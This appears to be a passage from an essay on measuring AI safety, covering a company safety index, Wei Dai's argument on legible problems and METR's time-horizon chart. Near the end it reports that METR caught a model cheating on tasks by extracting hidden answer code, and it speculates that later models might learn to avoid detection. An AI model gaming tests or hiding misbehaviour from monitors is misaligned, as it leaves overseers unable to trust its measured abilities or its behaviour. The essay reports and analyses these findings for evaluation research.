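| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

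The ranking depends heavily on how the institute combines existential safety, which here means preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems, with other concerns. Meta ranks above the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although both got better grades for current harms. Someone who cares mainly about what chatbots do to people today would put both ahead of Meta.

The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. If all seven experts graded each area, one expert giving OpenAI a B instead of a C in a single area would raise its overall score by about 0.024, probably enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

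Relying on experts lets the institute grade things no benchmark measures. This edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and the experts criticised Anthropic's military work. In Porter's terms, the index restores some of the professional opinion that accountants had to give up, although the institute turns much of it into numbers before readers see it.

The institute acknowledges that its assessment of current harms probably understates them because it still relies mainly on benchmarks and documented incidents. Some of these benchmarks may also partly measure general ability, the problem behind safetywashing. The institute lists harms that are hard to quantify or compare, including psychosis associated with AI use, effects on education and environmental costs. It says it intends to cover more of them, and that people should treat benchmark performance as a floor. A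 reader who sees only the grade doesn't know these harms are missing, though nobody designed the index to leave them out.

A company can also raise its grade without making a model safer. Two of the indicators are whether it completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Completing the survey has some value to the public, because the questions cover subjects such as whistleblower protection. Endorsing the call shows that a company agrees with a policy, which is a more doubtful measure of how safely it operates.

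There is little evidence so far that the index changes what companies do. In December 2025, the institute announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) that five companies had taken part in the survey, and called this a win for transparency. Five also took part in 2026, but the index had grown from eight companies to nine, and xAI had stopped responding. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so it might have published the framework anyway.

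Over the same period, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. The index did not prevent this, though the companies might have gone further without it. Nobody can compare the graded companies with similar ungraded ones, the way researchers compared New York's hospitals with those in other states.

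The grades attracted press coverage. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, compared the previous edition to a school report that companies would not want to put on the fridge. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the grades relied largely on public information and that only five companies had answered the survey. Coverage of a simple grade can therefore include some of the method behind it, at least when the reporter has space.

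### Why solving a visible problem might make things worse

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about risks from advanced AI, argued in 2025 that work on well-understood safety problems can be harmful even if it succeeds. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until it is solved. They may release a system despite an illegible problem because they don't see it. Solving the legible problems removes their reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

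Suppose the legible problems will take six years to solve and an illegible one will take ten, and leaders release a powerful system as soon as the legible problems are solved. The system is then in use for four years before anyone solves the illegible problem. If extra researchers finish the legible work in four years, that dangerous period grows to six years. If someone instead makes the leaders understand the illegible problem, they delay the release until it is solved in year ten, and the dangerous period disappears. Dai therefore considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

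A problem can be legible in this sense without a metric, though a failing score is an easy way to make leaders notice it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's list of his own attempts, suggests which problems may remain hard to see. His examples include AI systems that manipulate people unintentionally, and people whose values get worse when AI gives them great power. Either would be hard to test for with a set of 100 prompts.

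Critics replied that leaders do not wait for problems to be solved. If a company will release its system next year whatever problems remain, solving one of them makes the system safer without bringing the release forward, and Dai's argument fails. The weakened pledges to pause support this objection, as does some companies' condition that they will pause only if their competitors do.

But visible dangers sometimes do stop a release. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release in June 2026. An earlier Anthropic system had already found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, a danger officials could easily understand. Leaders evidently hold systems back over some legible problems but not others, so the effect Dai fears probably varies by problem.

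Dai himself raises another objection, which he associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People may have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a less legible one. For example, they may need to learn how to make today's chatbots follow instructions before they can control systems that know more than their supervisors. Dai replies that researchers should still ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The question is fair, but researchers who skip the easier problem may never learn the skills to answer it.

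Another critic thought the main danger was that progress on legible problems can make illegible ones worse, and gave the example of training chatbots on human approval. OpenAI's experience fits this concern, since training on user ratings can reduce the replies people complain about while encouraging flattery they enjoy.

Dai doubts that anyone could make all the problems on his list legible to the people who matter. He suggests it might be more effective to persuade leaders that they are probably missing important problems, so that they don't base major decisions only on the ones they can see. But this advice applies equally to every release, and leaders can't tell whether a concern that nobody can explain clearly is important or mistaken. Requiring clear evidence hides some real dangers, but it also filters out many bad ideas.

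His argument also applies to a simpler case that he does not discuss. Hausa speakers can tell when a chatbot gives them bad advice about self-harm. The problem is illegible only to leaders who neither speak Hausa nor have a test in it. Making such a problem legible may require little more than asking the people affected and passing on what they say.

### A chart that reporters could use

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its best-known measure is one of ability, not safety, but people use it to judge how soon AI might become dangerous. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed expressing a model's ability as the time that people need for tasks the model completes half the time. They called this its 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on programming and research tasks, has AI models attempt the same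 tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^b)

Here b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the time horizon is four hours, the model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. It reaches 98% only on tasks of about five minutes. A headline about a four-hour AI could therefore badly mislead an employer who needs near-perfect work, even if METR's figure is accurate. The five-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR has too few tasks to measure very high reliability.

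The chart of these time horizons spread far beyond AI research. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "fought to outdo" each other's scores. It adds that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. The article also explains that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research, and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely AI is to take over. Readers who saw the chart elsewhere may not have read those warnings.

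One of the chart's creators published a longer list of warnings through METR (2026). A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work by itself, and AI models usually finish much faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons for tasks that require using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

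He still stood by the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every six or seven months. Because models' horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold error in any one of them barely changes the slope, but it matters a great deal in a news story about which company is ahead. He saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the previous best. A correction METR (2026) made to its calculations lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, a change as large as those leads.

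Critics saw more serious problems with METR's time-horizon graph. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people, and argues that even experts will accept flawed research if it gives a "sheen of rigor" to a story they already believe. The small number of tasks seriously weakens comparisons between individual models, but does less damage to the long-run trend, which also depends on many shorter tasks.

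METR's measure is easy to report partly because METR wanted people to understand its methods, which it gives as one reason for fitting a simple curve. It also describes the result as an intuitive way to compare AI with people. Reporters' reasons for choosing this measure are more a matter of inference. Readers know what four hours of work is, but they would need an explanation to understand a score of 62 on an unfamiliar benchmark. A line that keeps rising also gives reporters a new story with every model.

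The measure publicly failed in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count such attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
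|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester leaves out the cheated tasks. Because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, these tasks are beyond the model's horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

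METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and most of the coverage conveyed this. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline and explained that a time horizon is not a running time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gave the different results, but also used the 11.3-hour figure to rank the model against two of Anthropic's. That ranking means little because the figure's margin of error runs from 5 to 40 hours.

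The rate of cheating became the new headline comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that the model had the highest rate ever recorded among publicly tested models. METR's claim was narrower, covering only the cheating it detected in models it tested with one particular set of software, and METR believed that the wording of the instructions could affect the rate.

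METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said their review had not changed its conclusions, but warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. This caveat matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the result, but it is much harder to show on a chart than a margin of error.

A lower cheating rate next time might not be good news either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out, and the usual pre-release tests do not provide it.
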